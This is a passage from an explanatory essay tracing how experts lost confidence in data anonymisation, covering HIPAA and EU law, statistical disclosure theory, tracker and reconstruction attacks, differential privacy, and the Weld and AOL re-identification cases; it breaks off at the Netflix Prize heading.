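# How experts lost confidence in anonymisation, and what that suggests about AI safety techniques

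## What anonymisation promised and who relied on it

Anonymisation, known in US health law as de-identification, means altering data about people so that nobody can link the records back to them. Hospitals, statistical offices and websites have used it for decades to share data they would otherwise have had to keep private. Between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, mathematical results and public demonstrations led many experts to stop accepting it as a guarantee, though laws still rely on it and some specialists maintain that it works when done carefully. The episode is relevant to AI safety because AI developers also have to decide how far to trust protective techniques that have looked sound so far.

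Anonymising data usually took little work. Someone at the hospital or company deleted the names and account numbers, removed a few other fields or made them less precise, and handed the file over. The file typically held microdata, meaning one record per person, because researchers can do much more with individual records than with totals or averages. Deleting a field is called suppression, and making a value less precise is called generalisation. For example, a birth date becomes a birth year, or a five-digit postcode keeps only its first three digits. A data holder who wants to keep each person's records linked can replace the name with a code, which is called pseudonymisation.

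Names are easy to remove from a dataset, but quasi-identifiers are harder to deal with. These are details, such as a birth date or postcode, that don't identify anyone on their own but can single someone out in combination. Re-identification is working out which person an anonymised record describes, usually by matching quasi-identifiers against auxiliary information, which is whatever the attacker already knows or can look up.

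In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm illustrated the procedure with an invented hospital table of twelve patients. The records for six of them, all white, are shown below before and after generalisation. The released version has no name column.

| Patient | Original details | Released details | Complaint (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 23 Oct 1964, male, 02138 | 1964, male, 021* | Short of breath |
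| Hilary | 15 Mar 1965, female, 02139 | 1965, female, 021* | Hypertension |
| Philip | 13 Aug 1964, male, 02139 | 1964, male, 021* | Aching joints |
| Jamie | 5 May 1964, male, 02139 | 1964, male, 021* | Fever |
| Sean | 13 Feb 1967, male, 02138 | 1967, male, 021* | Vomiting |
| Adrien | 21 Mar 1967, male, 02138 | 1967, male, 021* | Back pain |

A neighbour who knows Forest's race, birth date, sex and postcode now finds three matching rows with three different complaints, and can't tell which is his. But Hilary is the only white woman in the table, so anyone who knows she was a patient can see that she has hypertension. A real hospital file would be larger and have proportionally fewer people in Hilary's position, but Ohm notes that exactly these changes would satisfy the US health privacy rule. The hospital could instead have suppressed all four identifying fields, leaving only race and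 complaint. That would protect everyone, but Ohm judges that it would leave the data almost useless for research.

Ohm calls this practice release-and-forget. The holder alters the data once, hands it over, and doesn't try to track what happens to it next. The recipient might be the public, another company, or a different department of the same bank. The term doesn't cover publishing only totals, or keeping the data in-house and answering researchers' questions about it. Release-and-forget was attractive because holders could spread data widely and still promise privacy. But once they have released a file, they can do nothing when a new source of auxiliary information turns up.

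The practice rested on what Ohm called the robust anonymization assumption, the belief that technologists "could robustly protect people's privacy by making small changes to their data". He described this assumption as deeply flawed, though "not fundamentally incorrect".

### Statements of confidence

Ohm collected statements from people who held this belief, and they vary more than his label for them ("faith in anonymization") would suggest.

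Google promised to anonymise its search logs. Each log entry recorded the user's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. The address has four parts, and Google deleted the last one, which narrows a user down to a block of at most 256 addresses. Microsoft and Yahoo deleted the whole address. In 2008 Google conceded that complete anonymisation was hard to guarantee but believed its method made it "very unlikely users could be identified". *An Analysis of Google Logs Retention Policies* (2011) disputed this, arguing that the shortened logs could still contain quasi-identifiers and that nobody could assess their robustness without an external audit. Google has since taken the opposite position, and it had an obvious commercial reason for both. The EU ordered it to share anonymised search data with competitors, as Southern (2026) described in *Google Must Share Anonymized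 Search Data With Rivals*. Google appealed, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quoted its complaint that it would have to hand over search histories "without sufficient anonymization".

Two American task forces on counterterrorism data also endorsed anonymisation. The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC), which the Defense Department led after a controversy over its Total Information Awareness surveillance programme, recommended in 2004 that agencies anonymise data "whenever practicable". TAPAC confined its other recommendations to databases likely to include personally identifiable information, so the remaining safeguards would not apply to an agency that had anonymised its data.

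The second was a Markle Foundation task force, whose members included Eric Holder, later Attorney General. Its report *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003) proposed that analysts search for suspicious patterns in data with the identities masked. Ohm quotes this as another example of faith in anonymisation, but it is a weak one because the proposal was quite different from release-and-forget. Analysts would have had to make a documented case before seeing anyone's identity, auditors would have tracked how they used the data, and most of the data would have stayed with the companies that collected it.

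Ohm cites a 2009 research ethics textbook by Adil Shamoo and David Resnik, who called re-identification of genetic data "a remote possibility in some situations" and thought anonymisation would help to ensure confidentiality in most cases. The legal scholars Ira Rubinstein, Ronald Lee and Paul Schwartz reported a "consensus view" in 2008 that anonymisation was essential when the government searches personal data for patterns. They could have held that view while doubting that anonymisation was enough.

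The strongest wording came from Barbara Evans, a scholar of medical privacy, who wrote of data stripped of identifiers so thoroughly that "future reidentification would be impossible". Evans later told Ohm that she was describing how regulators and others in bioethics commonly understood the word "anonymisation", not giving her own opinion of what was feasible, and Ohm printed the correction in a footnote. The correction arguably makes the passage better evidence of what others believed, since Evans was reporting a usage common across the field.

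So the only unqualified guarantee in Ohm's collection describes other people's usage, and Google and the textbook both hedged. Ohm also chose the quotations to support a thesis. But several of them date from 2008 and 2009, after journalists had traced a woman through the search records that AOL released in 2006, so the people quoted had at least some reason for doubt and stayed confident anyway. The law is better evidence of how much people trusted anonymisation, because it shows what they allowed to happen to anonymised data.

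### The belief in law

The US Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule to implement it. The rule does not apply to patient data that a hospital or insurer has de-identified by either of two methods, which HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains.

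Under the first route, Safe Harbor, the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier for patients and their relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, telephone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints, full-face photographs and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The holder keeps only the year of any date, groups ages of 90 and above into one category, and may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

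Under the second route, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical experience must find that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold any particular qualification. It mentions k-anonymity, which requires every record to match at least k people, but lets the expert choose k. An expert's finding need not have an expiry date, although some practitioners add one because technology and available information change. Safe Harbor is more commonly used, according to NCVHS (2017), a federal advisory committee on health data.

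HHS acknowledges that both routes leave a very small risk of re-identification. Yet once data has been de-identified by either route, the Privacy Rule doesn't restrict its use or disclosure, and the holder doesn't have to ask the recipient to sign anything.

Ohm objected that the Safe Harbor list treats every field not on it as harmless. A hospital's name, a diagnosis and the year of a visit can all stay in the file, and an attacker with rich auxiliary information can use them. When he wrote, HHS had not amended the list in almost a decade. In 2004 SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS on protecting human research subjects, had asked it to loosen the list by cutting the number of identifiers that researchers had to remove, arguing that the existing standard risked making critical research "excessively costly and troublesome".

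European lawmakers made a similar exemption without using a list. The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1995) covered personal data in every industry, but recital 26, one of the explanatory clauses at its head, exempted data "rendered anonymous" so that the person is no longer identifiable. To judge whether someone is identifiable, one had to consider "all the means likely reasonably to be used" by the data holder or by anyone else. Unlike a fixed list, this test changes with technology. Ohm thought it would reach too far, because each new kind of re-identification would bring more data under the Directive until it covered practically everything. The exemption survives in the current General Data Protection Regulation, and a Spanish regulator's guide, AEPD's *10 Misunderstandings Related to Anonymisation*, quotes that regulation's definition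 of anonymous data.

Both systems treated data as either regulated or unregulated. *A principled approach to defining anonymization* describes their shared idea of anonymisation as a process that turns regulated data into unregulated data by destroying its link to the people concerned. A technique that only lowers risk fits badly with such a rule, because the rule has no category in between.

### Lower risk, or a guarantee

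Saying that anonymisation lowers the risk of re-identification is different from saying that it guarantees privacy. A guarantee here means protection against every attacker in some stated class. A claim of lower risk is about how often attackers succeed, and accepts that some will.

The first claim is well supported. HHS cites estimates that full birth date, sex and five-digit postcode together single out more than half of US residents, while birth year, sex and the first three digits of the postcode single out about 0.04 percent. Making these details less precise therefore makes a person much harder to identify from them, but it doesn't necessarily protect her from an attacker who knows her diagnosis and which hospital treated her.

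People shifted from one claim to the other partly because of the vocabulary. Ohm argued that "anonymise" ought to mean trying to make data anonymous, but that experts and laypeople alike took it to mean succeeding. He wanted to replace it with "scrub", since one can scrub too little. Teague, Culnane and Rubinstein, writing for the privacy regulator in Victoria, Australia, said that "de-identify" was "highly ambiguous". They warned that someone could take reasonable steps to de-identify detailed records and not realise that people in them were still identifiable. The same shift occurs in recital 26, which begins with the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, which is a question of risk, and ends by referring to data in a form where identification is "no longer possible".

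When challenged, defenders of the HIPAA standard have fallen back on the weaker claim. Deven McGraw, then a senior health privacy official at HHS, said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that the standard never aimed at "zero risk", which is a fair reading of the text. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, whose research had shaped the rule's treatment of birth dates and postcodes, objected in the same article that the regulation never defines how much risk counts as minimal. This makes the weaker claim hard to test.

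The two claims also require different evidence. One successful attack refutes a guarantee that covered that kind of attacker. It reveals very little about average risk, because estimating that requires knowing how many records attackers tried to re-identify and how many they got right. Years without a known attack are compatible with low risk, but they can't establish a guarantee, and a thief who re-identifies a medical file has no reason to announce it. Much of the later disagreement between specialists comes from one side attacking the guarantee while the other defends the reduction in risk.

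### Whose confidence

Data holders had the most to gain from believing in anonymisation and made the plainest promises. The personal finance sites Mint and Wesabe told customers they would anonymise spending data before sharing it. In his 2024 talk *How We Can Save Anonymization*, Daniel Simmons-Marengo, a former co-lead of Google's anonymisation team, summarised the industry's promise as "This data cannot harm you" and said the industry had repeatedly broken it. He still thinks effective anonymisation is possible.

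Lawyers and regulators mostly relied on technical people to assure them that anonymisation worked, and then built rules on that assurance. Ohm wrote in 2010 that much of the remaining confidence in anonymisation was among lawyers, regulators and business executives. They were willing to admit that it was weaker than they had assumed, but hoped that small repairs would be enough. He expected most privacy experts to take at least five years to give it up.

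Computer scientists devised most of the attacks, though Ohm reports that the attacks' success surprised even them. Arvind Narayanan and Ed Felten, two of the most sceptical, argued in Princeton CITP's *No silver bullet* that there was no evidence of de-identification working "either in theory or in practice".

Of the groups that relied on anonymisation, official statisticians fit a story of lost confidence least well. They had a professional duty to anonymise data, but they also had a research field, statistical disclosure limitation, that measured what a release might reveal. Specialists in that field still defend anonymisation. *Functional Anonymisation and the Data Environment* argues that it can protect people if it is "properly conceived and effectively conducted", which the paper says requires considering far more than the data itself. Doubts in the field are also old. Ivan Fellegi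 published a paper on statistical confidentiality in 1972, and Tore Dalenius published one on controlling disclosure in 1977, about two decades before Congress passed HIPAA.

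## Mathematical warnings before the public failures

Official statisticians began to study disclosure partly because of public opposition to censuses in Europe from the 1960s, according to a history of the field by the statistician Natalie Shlomo. The Netherlands held its last traditional census in 1971. Computers had also made it possible to produce far more tables from one survey than anyone could check by hand.

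### Disclosure from published tables

Fellegi, an official at Statistics Canada, wrote in 1972 that disclosure occurs when someone recognises a respondent by his characteristics and learns something new about him. Fellegi and Phillips (1974), in *Statistical Confidentiality*, gave the example of Joe Smith, the only statistician in his town's synthetic textile industry. A table of occupations by industry has a 1 in Joe's cell. A reader who recognises him there learns nothing new, because she had to know his occupation and industry to find him. But if the statistical office also breaks the table down by age, she learns that he is between 30 and 39.

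Tables that are each safe alone can reveal confidential information when combined. Fellegi called this residual disclosure and proved the exact condition under which it occurs. Checking the condition means calculating the rank of a matrix that grows with the number of published cells. This was feasible for a small, fixed set of tables. But users of Canada's 1971 census could order tables for any area they outlined on a map, and Fellegi and Phillips considered the check computationally impossible in that case.

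Simple repairs didn't work either. If the office hides a cell, readers can often recover it from the totals. Ordinary rounding can fail too, as in this table, where the office has rounded every number to the nearest multiple of 5:

| | Column A | Column B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A number that rounds to 0 is at most 2, and one that rounds to 5 is at least 3. Each row must therefore have at least 1 in column B, but column B adds up to at most 2. So both cells in column B must be 1, and both cells in column A must be 2.

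Statistics Canada rounded at random instead. A 6, for example, became 5 with probability four-fifths and 10 with probability one-fifth. The results were right on average, but the method prevented this kind of deduction. The office used it for all its publications from the 1971 population census.

Tore Dalenius proposed a much broader definition in 1977. Under it, a disclosure occurs if published statistics let someone determine any characteristic of a person more accurately than they could without the statistics. The definition applies to tables and microdata, and it protects even people who weren't in the survey. Suppose a neighbour knows that a man earns twice the local average. Once a statistical office publishes the average, the neighbour can work out the man's salary, whether or not the man took part in the survey.

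Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved a general result of this kind in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010). They showed that any useful database can reveal something about a person that couldn't be learned without it, because someone can combine the database with auxiliary information, like the neighbour's knowledge in the example.

Dwork and Naor treated this as Dalenius's goal, but his contemporaries read him differently. A group of US government statisticians, with Dalenius as an ex officio member, reprinted his definition in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978). They wrote that neither he nor they meant agencies to prevent every such disclosure, since this would have drastically reduced the statistics available. They wanted a definition that covered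 every potential disclosure, so that an agency could decide which ones to accept.

### The tracker

A data holder can also keep the records and answer questions about them with counts or totals, so that users never see an individual record. An obvious safeguard is to refuse questions that cover too few people, but Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that users can almost always get around it.

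They invented a database of 12 people at a university. The system refuses any question that covers fewer than two people or more than ten. (It needs the upper limit because a user could otherwise subtract a total for eleven people from the total for all twelve.) Five of the twelve are women:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
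| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

An attacker knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants to find out her salary. The system would refuse a direct question, so the attacker asks for the total salary of all the women, which is $90,000, and then for the total salary of all the women except computer science professors, which is $75,000. The system answers both questions because they cover five and four people. Neither total reveals anyone's salary by itself, but the difference between them is Dodd's salary, $15,000.

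This method needs a new pair of questions for each target. Denning and colleagues also found a general tracker, a single group that an attacker can use to pad any forbidden question. In this database, men are such a group. The attacker asks for the total salary of everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000), and then of everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Together the two answers count Dodd twice and everyone else once, and they add up to $209,000. The attacker can then add the men's total to the women's to get the total for all twelve people, $194,000. Subtracting this from $209,000 leaves Dodd's salary, $15,000.

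A stricter minimum group size doesn't help much. A general tracker always exists if the minimum is no more than a quarter of the database and people's characteristics divide them into enough distinguishable groups. A version with two padding groups works for minimums of up to a third. With a minimum that high, the system refuses so many questions that it loses much of its value to researchers.

Trackers were also easy to find. Jan Schlörer, who had discovered the earlier method, found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker for that patient within 1,024 questions. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep its records completely secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user chooses. The possible remedies they listed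 included adding random errors to the data or the answers.

### How much noise is enough

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large those errors must be. In their model, a database holds one secret yes/no value for each of n people, such as whether they have tested positive for a disease. The attacker can name any group of people and ask how many of them have a "yes". The system answers with a number that may be off by up to some maximum. Choromanski and Malkin, who extended the attack, note that it restricts only the size of the errors, so it works however they are chosen within that limit.

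The attacker asks about many random groups, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each person, and then looks for a list of n guesses consistent with all the answers. At least one such list exists, because the true list is consistent. The attack works if every badly wrong list is inconsistent with at least one answer.

Suppose there are 10,000 people, the maximum error is 5, and a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 of the people. A random group contains roughly half of those 1,000, and the false "yes" guesses partly cancel the false "no" guesses. The list's count for the group therefore differs from the true count by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about 16 (half the square root of 1,000). The true count is always within 5 of the system's answer, so the list is ruled out if its count is more than 10 away from the true count, and each question has at least about an even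 chance of ruling it out this way. There are 2^10,000 possible lists, but after 20,000 questions, every list still consistent with the answers is almost certainly right about more than 90 percent of the people.

The square root of n appears in the theorem for the same reason. If a list is wrong about a fixed share of people, its counts typically differ from the true counts by some multiple of the square root of n, and much smaller errors in the database's answers can't hide that difference. As n grows, the share of people the attacker gets wrong shrinks towards zero. Checking every possible list would take too long, so Dinur and Nissim let each guess be a fraction between 0 and 1. This turns the search into a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. The attacker then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1.

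Research can tolerate some errors around the square root of n. A random survey of 10,000 people already has a sampling error of about 50 on a count near 5,000. But errors of this size don't guarantee privacy, because an attacker who could ask about every possible group would defeat any error smaller than a certain fraction of n. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a summary from a textbook by Dwork and Aaron Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

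The theorem is less informative about released microdata. An ordinary anonymised file already contains the sensitive values, so the attacker has nothing to reconstruct. The file leaves out the names, and Dinur and Nissim's result doesn't establish whether an attacker can find them. Their attacker also has to choose groups person by person, which is impossible if several people in the file share the same released details.

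It does apply when the holder has changed the sensitive values, for example by adding noise or generating artificial records. If the altered file still gives accurate counts for a great many groups of known people, an attacker can calculate those counts and use them as the answers. The same is true of a large collection of published tables, and the US Census Bureau later used a reconstruction attack on its own tables.

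### Differential privacy

Reconstruction attacks led directly to the definition of differential privacy, which Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published in 2006. The definition limits how much the published results can depend on a person's own record, not everything that someone might learn about that person.

Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised procedure M for publishing results is differentially private, with parameter ε (epsilon), if for every set S of possible results:

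Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

At an epsilon of 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of the record as with the other. This holds whatever auxiliary information the attacker has, so it is a guarantee in the strict sense. But the definition doesn't specify which epsilon is small enough. It also doesn't protect the man whose neighbour knows that he earns twice the average. The neighbour can estimate his income from the published average, which would be almost the same without his record.

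Counts are the simplest case. Changing one person's record changes a count by at most 1. The data holder adds to the count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides, in proportion to e^(−ε|x|). If the true count changes by 1, the peak moves by 1, and the probability of any given result changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people at an epsilon of 1, and about 14 at an epsilon of 0.1. Noise of this size hardly matters for a count of 10,000, but it can be larger than a count of 3.

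Each further release gives the attacker more evidence. If the holder draws fresh noise each time, the factors multiply, so the epsilons add up. Two releases with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of 2. A holder who wants to publish 100 counts with a total epsilon of 1 can give each count an epsilon of only 0.01, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 141. Mathematicians later found tighter ways of adding up the loss, but publishing more answers still reduces either accuracy or privacy.

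The protection can weaken quickly with repeated releases. Suppose an attacker knows every record in a medical database except one woman's, and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 999. One release at an epsilon of 1 can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.718, which would raise the probability to about 0.27 percent (2.718 / (2.718 + 999)). Ten such releases can multiply the odds by up to e^10, or about 22,026, which would raise the probability to about 96 percent (22,026 / (22,026 + 999)).

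These figures are worst-case bounds. If the ten releases are noisy counts of people with the disease, and she does have it, the attacker reaches 96 percent only if none of the ten counts comes out below the true number, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The attacker would typically end up nearer 4 percent, though results vary widely. The bound shows only that the holder can't rely on ten releases to keep the attacker uncertain.

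### Why practice changed so little

Statistical agencies responded to some of this work. Besides Canada's random rounding, the US Social Security Administration added small random changes to earnings in one of its files. In 1978, Dalenius and Steven Reiss proposed swapping values between records, as *Data Swapping* recounts. But agencies kept releasing microdata, and hospitals and companies mostly kept deleting or coarsening a few fields.

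This might be partly because the tracker and Dinur and Nissim's theorem concerned query systems, while most data holders were releasing files. But Fellegi's and Dalenius's warnings were not limited to query systems. Fellegi had proposed that no microdata file should contain a unique record, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology discussed the idea in 1978. The committee noted that ten characteristics with four categories each allow over a million combinations, and considered it "virtually certain" that many records in a detailed file would be unique in the whole population. It rejected Fellegi's rule because hardly any detailed file could comply, and the people releasing these files continued to do so despite knowing about the problem.

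Another possibility is that policymakers didn't read the technical literature that contained the warnings. This fits lawyers and legal scholars reasonably well. Ohm complained in 2010 that they and the regulators had paid the problem "scant attention". Klinefelter and Chin (2012) were still introducing differential privacy to a legal audience in *Differential Privacy as a Response to the Reidentification Threat*. Computer scientists may have lost interest too. Sartor, in *Data Anonymization*, says they had by the mid-1980s, though he was writing for a company that sold anonymisation software. The 2003 theorem came too late to shape the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which HHS had already written.

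But the older warnings had reached the US government. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (later HHS) quoted Fellegi's account of disclosure, including the danger that someone would identify people by adding outside information to a file. In 1975 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to consider whether anyone could deduce identities from public records. The officials who wrote these documents understood how re-identification worked.

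The explanation that best fits the record is that nobody could point to a victim. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology looked for one. In January 1977 it placed a notice in the *Statistical Reporter* asking about anyone harmed by statistical disclosure, and received no replies. It also asked the head of a federal privacy commission and its own colleagues, who knew of no cases either. It found only complaints that census totals by postcode had led to more junk mail. This was weak evidence of safety, since few victims would have known they were victims or read the *Statistical Reporter*, but it meant that nobody could cite a case to support the warnings.

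The drawbacks of protection were easier to see. The Law Enforcement Assistance Administration complained that the Census Bureau's rules had seriously handicapped users of its crime survey. In 1975 advisers from the American Statistical Association warned the bureau against the "temptation to set excessive standards" aimed at stopping a determined analyst. Even Fellegi favoured releasing samples of census records. He argued that the research greatly benefited society and that someone looking for a particular person had little to gain from the samples.

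Companies got more attention than individuals. When the Federal Trade Commission planned to publish financial totals by industry, large corporations went to court and presented a method for estimating a single company's figures from those totals. The commission promised not to publish totals for fewer than four companies, or any number from which someone could work out such a total, but it refused to rule out approximate estimates. The companies knew what they stood to lose and could pay for the analysis, whereas a hospital patient usually wouldn't know that a file existed.

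The official statisticians also had sensible reasons to think their files were fairly safe. One annual survey file included about 1 in 1,400 of the population, so anyone searching it for a particular person would almost certainly fail. The Census Bureau identified no area with fewer than 250,000 people. But these protections depended on how the bureau built its files, and they were absent when someone released records for every patient in a hospital. Some federal files already lacked them. The National Center for Health Statistics sold records covering at least half of US births, which included the mother's county and both parents' age, race and education. Buyers signed a simple statement that they would use the records for statistics.

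The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology also assumed that voter lists held too few details to match against the files it had examined. Two decades later, Latanya Sweeney used such a list to find a governor's hospital records. The committee was more perceptive about motive. It described a "fishing expedition", in which someone searches a file for any record they recognise, and noted that this would take few resources. It saw no profit in such a search, but thought somebody might try one to discredit an agency or the practice of releasing microdata. As late as 2005 the German statistician Rainer Lenz, whom Sartor quotes, argued that such an attacker "cannot be considered" because the attack would cost more than the information was worth. Researchers who wanted to show that re-identification was possible later carried out the best-known attacks, including the one on Netflix's film ratings.

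## Three public re-identifications: Governor Weld, AOL and Netflix

In 1977, US government statisticians looked for victims of statistical disclosure and found none. Between 1997 and 2008, a graduate student, two newspaper reporters and two computer scientists identified people in datasets whose holders had removed the names. These cases persuaded far more people than the earlier mathematics had, although some rest on stronger evidence than others.

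### Governor Weld's hospital records

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission (GIC), which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, began giving researchers records of the employees' medical visits after deleting names, addresses and social security numbers. *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (Sweeney, 1997) reported that the file covered about 135,000 employees and family members. Each visit had nearly 100 fields, including the patient's birth date, sex and postcode, the visit's date and the main diagnosis. According to Ohm, who relied on a later account by the law professor Henry Greely, Governor William Weld assured the public that GIC had protected patients' privacy by deleting the identifiers.

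The file was more detailed than some of its users needed. One researcher who had a copy said she could have managed with only the year of birth. Sweeney calculated that an average of three people in the file shared each combination of full birth date and sex. If the file had given only the year of birth instead of the full date, the average would have been 1,125.

Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, went looking for Weld's records. She knew he lived in Cambridge, so she bought the city's voter roll on two diskettes for twenty dollars, as she recounts in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. The roll gave the name, address, postcode, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Six of them had Weld's birth date, according to Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*. Three of the six were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode. She looked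 up his birth date, sex and postcode in the GIC file and, according to Ohm, sent his diagnoses and prescriptions to his office.

Birth date alone singled out 12 percent of the voters on the roll. Birth date and sex together singled out 29 percent, birth date and five-digit postcode 69 percent, and birth date and full nine-digit postcode 97 percent. Sweeney later estimated that birth date, sex and five-digit postcode single out 87 percent of Americans.

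In March 1997 Sweeney testified to a committee of Massachusetts legislators, who had assumed that de-identified records were anonymous. When HHS proposed the HIPAA Privacy Rule in 1999, it cited her MIT study as showing that 97 percent of the people in Cambridge whose data included a birth date and nine-digit postcode "could be identified with certainty". This overstated the result. She had found that the combination was unique for 97 percent of the people on the city's voter roll, and many residents of Cambridge weren't on the roll.

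### Barth-Jones's criticism

Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, based his first objection in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) on those missing residents. He estimated from census figures that about 99,400 people lived in Cambridge at the time, so the roll left out about 45 percent of them, including about 31,000 adults. A man who is the only one on the roll with his birth date and postcode may still have an unregistered neighbour who shares both, and the hospital record could be the neighbour's. To rule this out, an attacker needs a complete list of the population, which hardly anyone has. Sweeney herself had warned in 1997 that local census lists were usually inaccurate in college towns, and Cambridge is home to both Harvard and MIT.

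Barth-Jones then calculated how much this mattered for Weld, who was 50. The 2000 census counted 174 men of that age in Weld's postcode, 02138. Suppose the number was the same in 1996 and that birthdays are spread evenly over the year. Each of the other 173 men then has a 364 in 365 chance of not sharing Weld's birthday, and the chance that none of them shares it is

(364/365)^173 ≈ 0.62

With 150 men instead of 174, the figure is 66 percent. Barth-Jones concluded that the match with the voter roll had about a 35 percent chance of being wrong. A match for a younger man would have been much less likely to be right, because the same postcode had about a thousand 20-year-old men and only about 6 percent of them would have had a birth date that none of the others shared.

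The calculation is correct, but it understates how good the match was. It treats all 173 men as possibly unregistered, although the roll had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones himself estimated that the roll lacked about 35 percent of the city's adults. If that share held for men of Weld's age, only about 61 of the 173 were missing, and the chance that none of them shared his birthday is (364/365)^61, or about 85 percent.

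An unregistered man with the same birthday would have caused confusion only if he had been in the GIC file, and GIC insured about 135,000 people in a state of roughly six million. GIC almost certainly insured Weld, since he was the governor. If both men had been in the file, Sweeney would have found two patients with the same details and known that the match was ambiguous.

Barth-Jones's other objection, that the voter roll was "superfluous", is stronger. On 18 May 1996 Weld collapsed on stage while receiving an honorary degree at Bentley College. Television stations showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported that an ambulance had taken him to Deaconess Waltham Hospital, where doctors gave him a stress test, a chest X-ray and an electrocardiogram, and that he went home the next day with a diagnosis of flu. Anyone who had read the news could search the file for that hospital stay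 without using the voter roll.

An attacker looking for an ordinary Cambridge resident wouldn't usually have known whether that person was insured by GIC or had been in hospital. Barth-Jones estimated that about 29,000 people, 29 percent of the city's residents, were both on the voter roll and likely to be unique by birth date, sex and postcode. Only those who were also in the GIC file were at risk, and he thought they were a small proportion.

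The Weld case shows that the assurance about the GIC file was false. The file had no names in it, but someone who knew a few facts about a patient could still find his diagnoses and prescriptions. Those facts came from the news in Weld's case, but a patient's relatives, colleagues or employer may also know when and where he was in hospital. The case doesn't show that someone with twenty dollars and a voter roll could find any patient, although people often cite it that way.

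Sweeney later tested whether a patient had to be famous to be re-identified. Washington State sold a $50 file of nearly all its hospital stays in a given year. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), Sweeney compared the file with local newspaper stories containing the word "hospitalized". She matched 43 percent of 81 cases, according to *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy, One State at a Time* (Black, 2017), and the state responded by restricting access to its more detailed files. This suggests that a patient doesn't have to be famous, but newspapers had reported all of these stays, so the result doesn't answer Barth-Jones's point about patients whose stays never made the news.

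Barth-Jones accepts that the Weld case improved the law. He calculates that, if HIPAA's Safe Harbor rules had applied to the GIC file, an attacker with a voter roll would have found about 7,300 other people matching Weld's remaining details. But this calculation covers only the voter roll attack, which he had just argued was unnecessary. Anyone who read the newspapers in May 1996 also knew Weld's hospital, diagnosis and year of treatment, which Safe Harbor leaves in the file. Whether those details would identify him depends on how many men of his age the hospital treated for flu that year.

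### Thelma Arnold's searches

On 3 August 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries on a website for researchers. They came from 650,000 people and covered three months. Search companies normally kept such data secret, so academics were delighted. AOL had pseudonymised the data by deleting the IP addresses and replacing each username with a number, but had done nothing else to protect users.

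The identifying details in AOL's file were in the queries themselves, because people search for their own surnames, their towns and local businesses. The file had no column of birth dates or postcodes that AOL could have made less precise. A single search for a surname or a town reveals little, but AOL had labelled each person's queries with the same number, which linked everything that person had typed in three months.

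Bloggers began searching the file for shocking or amusing search histories. User 17556639, for example, had looked up "how to kill your wife". Most bloggers condemned AOL, but a few pointed out that nobody had connected a search history to a person. In a post dated 4 August and quoted by Ohm, the blogger Greg Linden complained that "just the theoretical possibility is enough to create a privacy firestorm".

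On 9 August the *New York Times* reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller named user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. They had found her through the user's searches for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular housing development. She confirmed that the searches were hers, including "numb fingers" and "dog that urinates on everything". AOL had already taken the file down, but other people had copies.

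Linden was right that nobody had produced an example, but the file had been public for only a few days, so this mostly reflected how little time anyone had spent looking for one.

Arnold confirmed the match herself, so we know it was correct. But the reporters could choose a user who had left plain clues, and nobody knows how many of the other 650,000 users they could have identified. They also worked by hand, which limits how many people anyone can trace, although language models can now do some of this work.

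AOL fired both the researcher who had released the data and his supervisor. Its chief technology officer, Maureen Govern, resigned. A year later the research group still had no working website.

### The Netflix Prize

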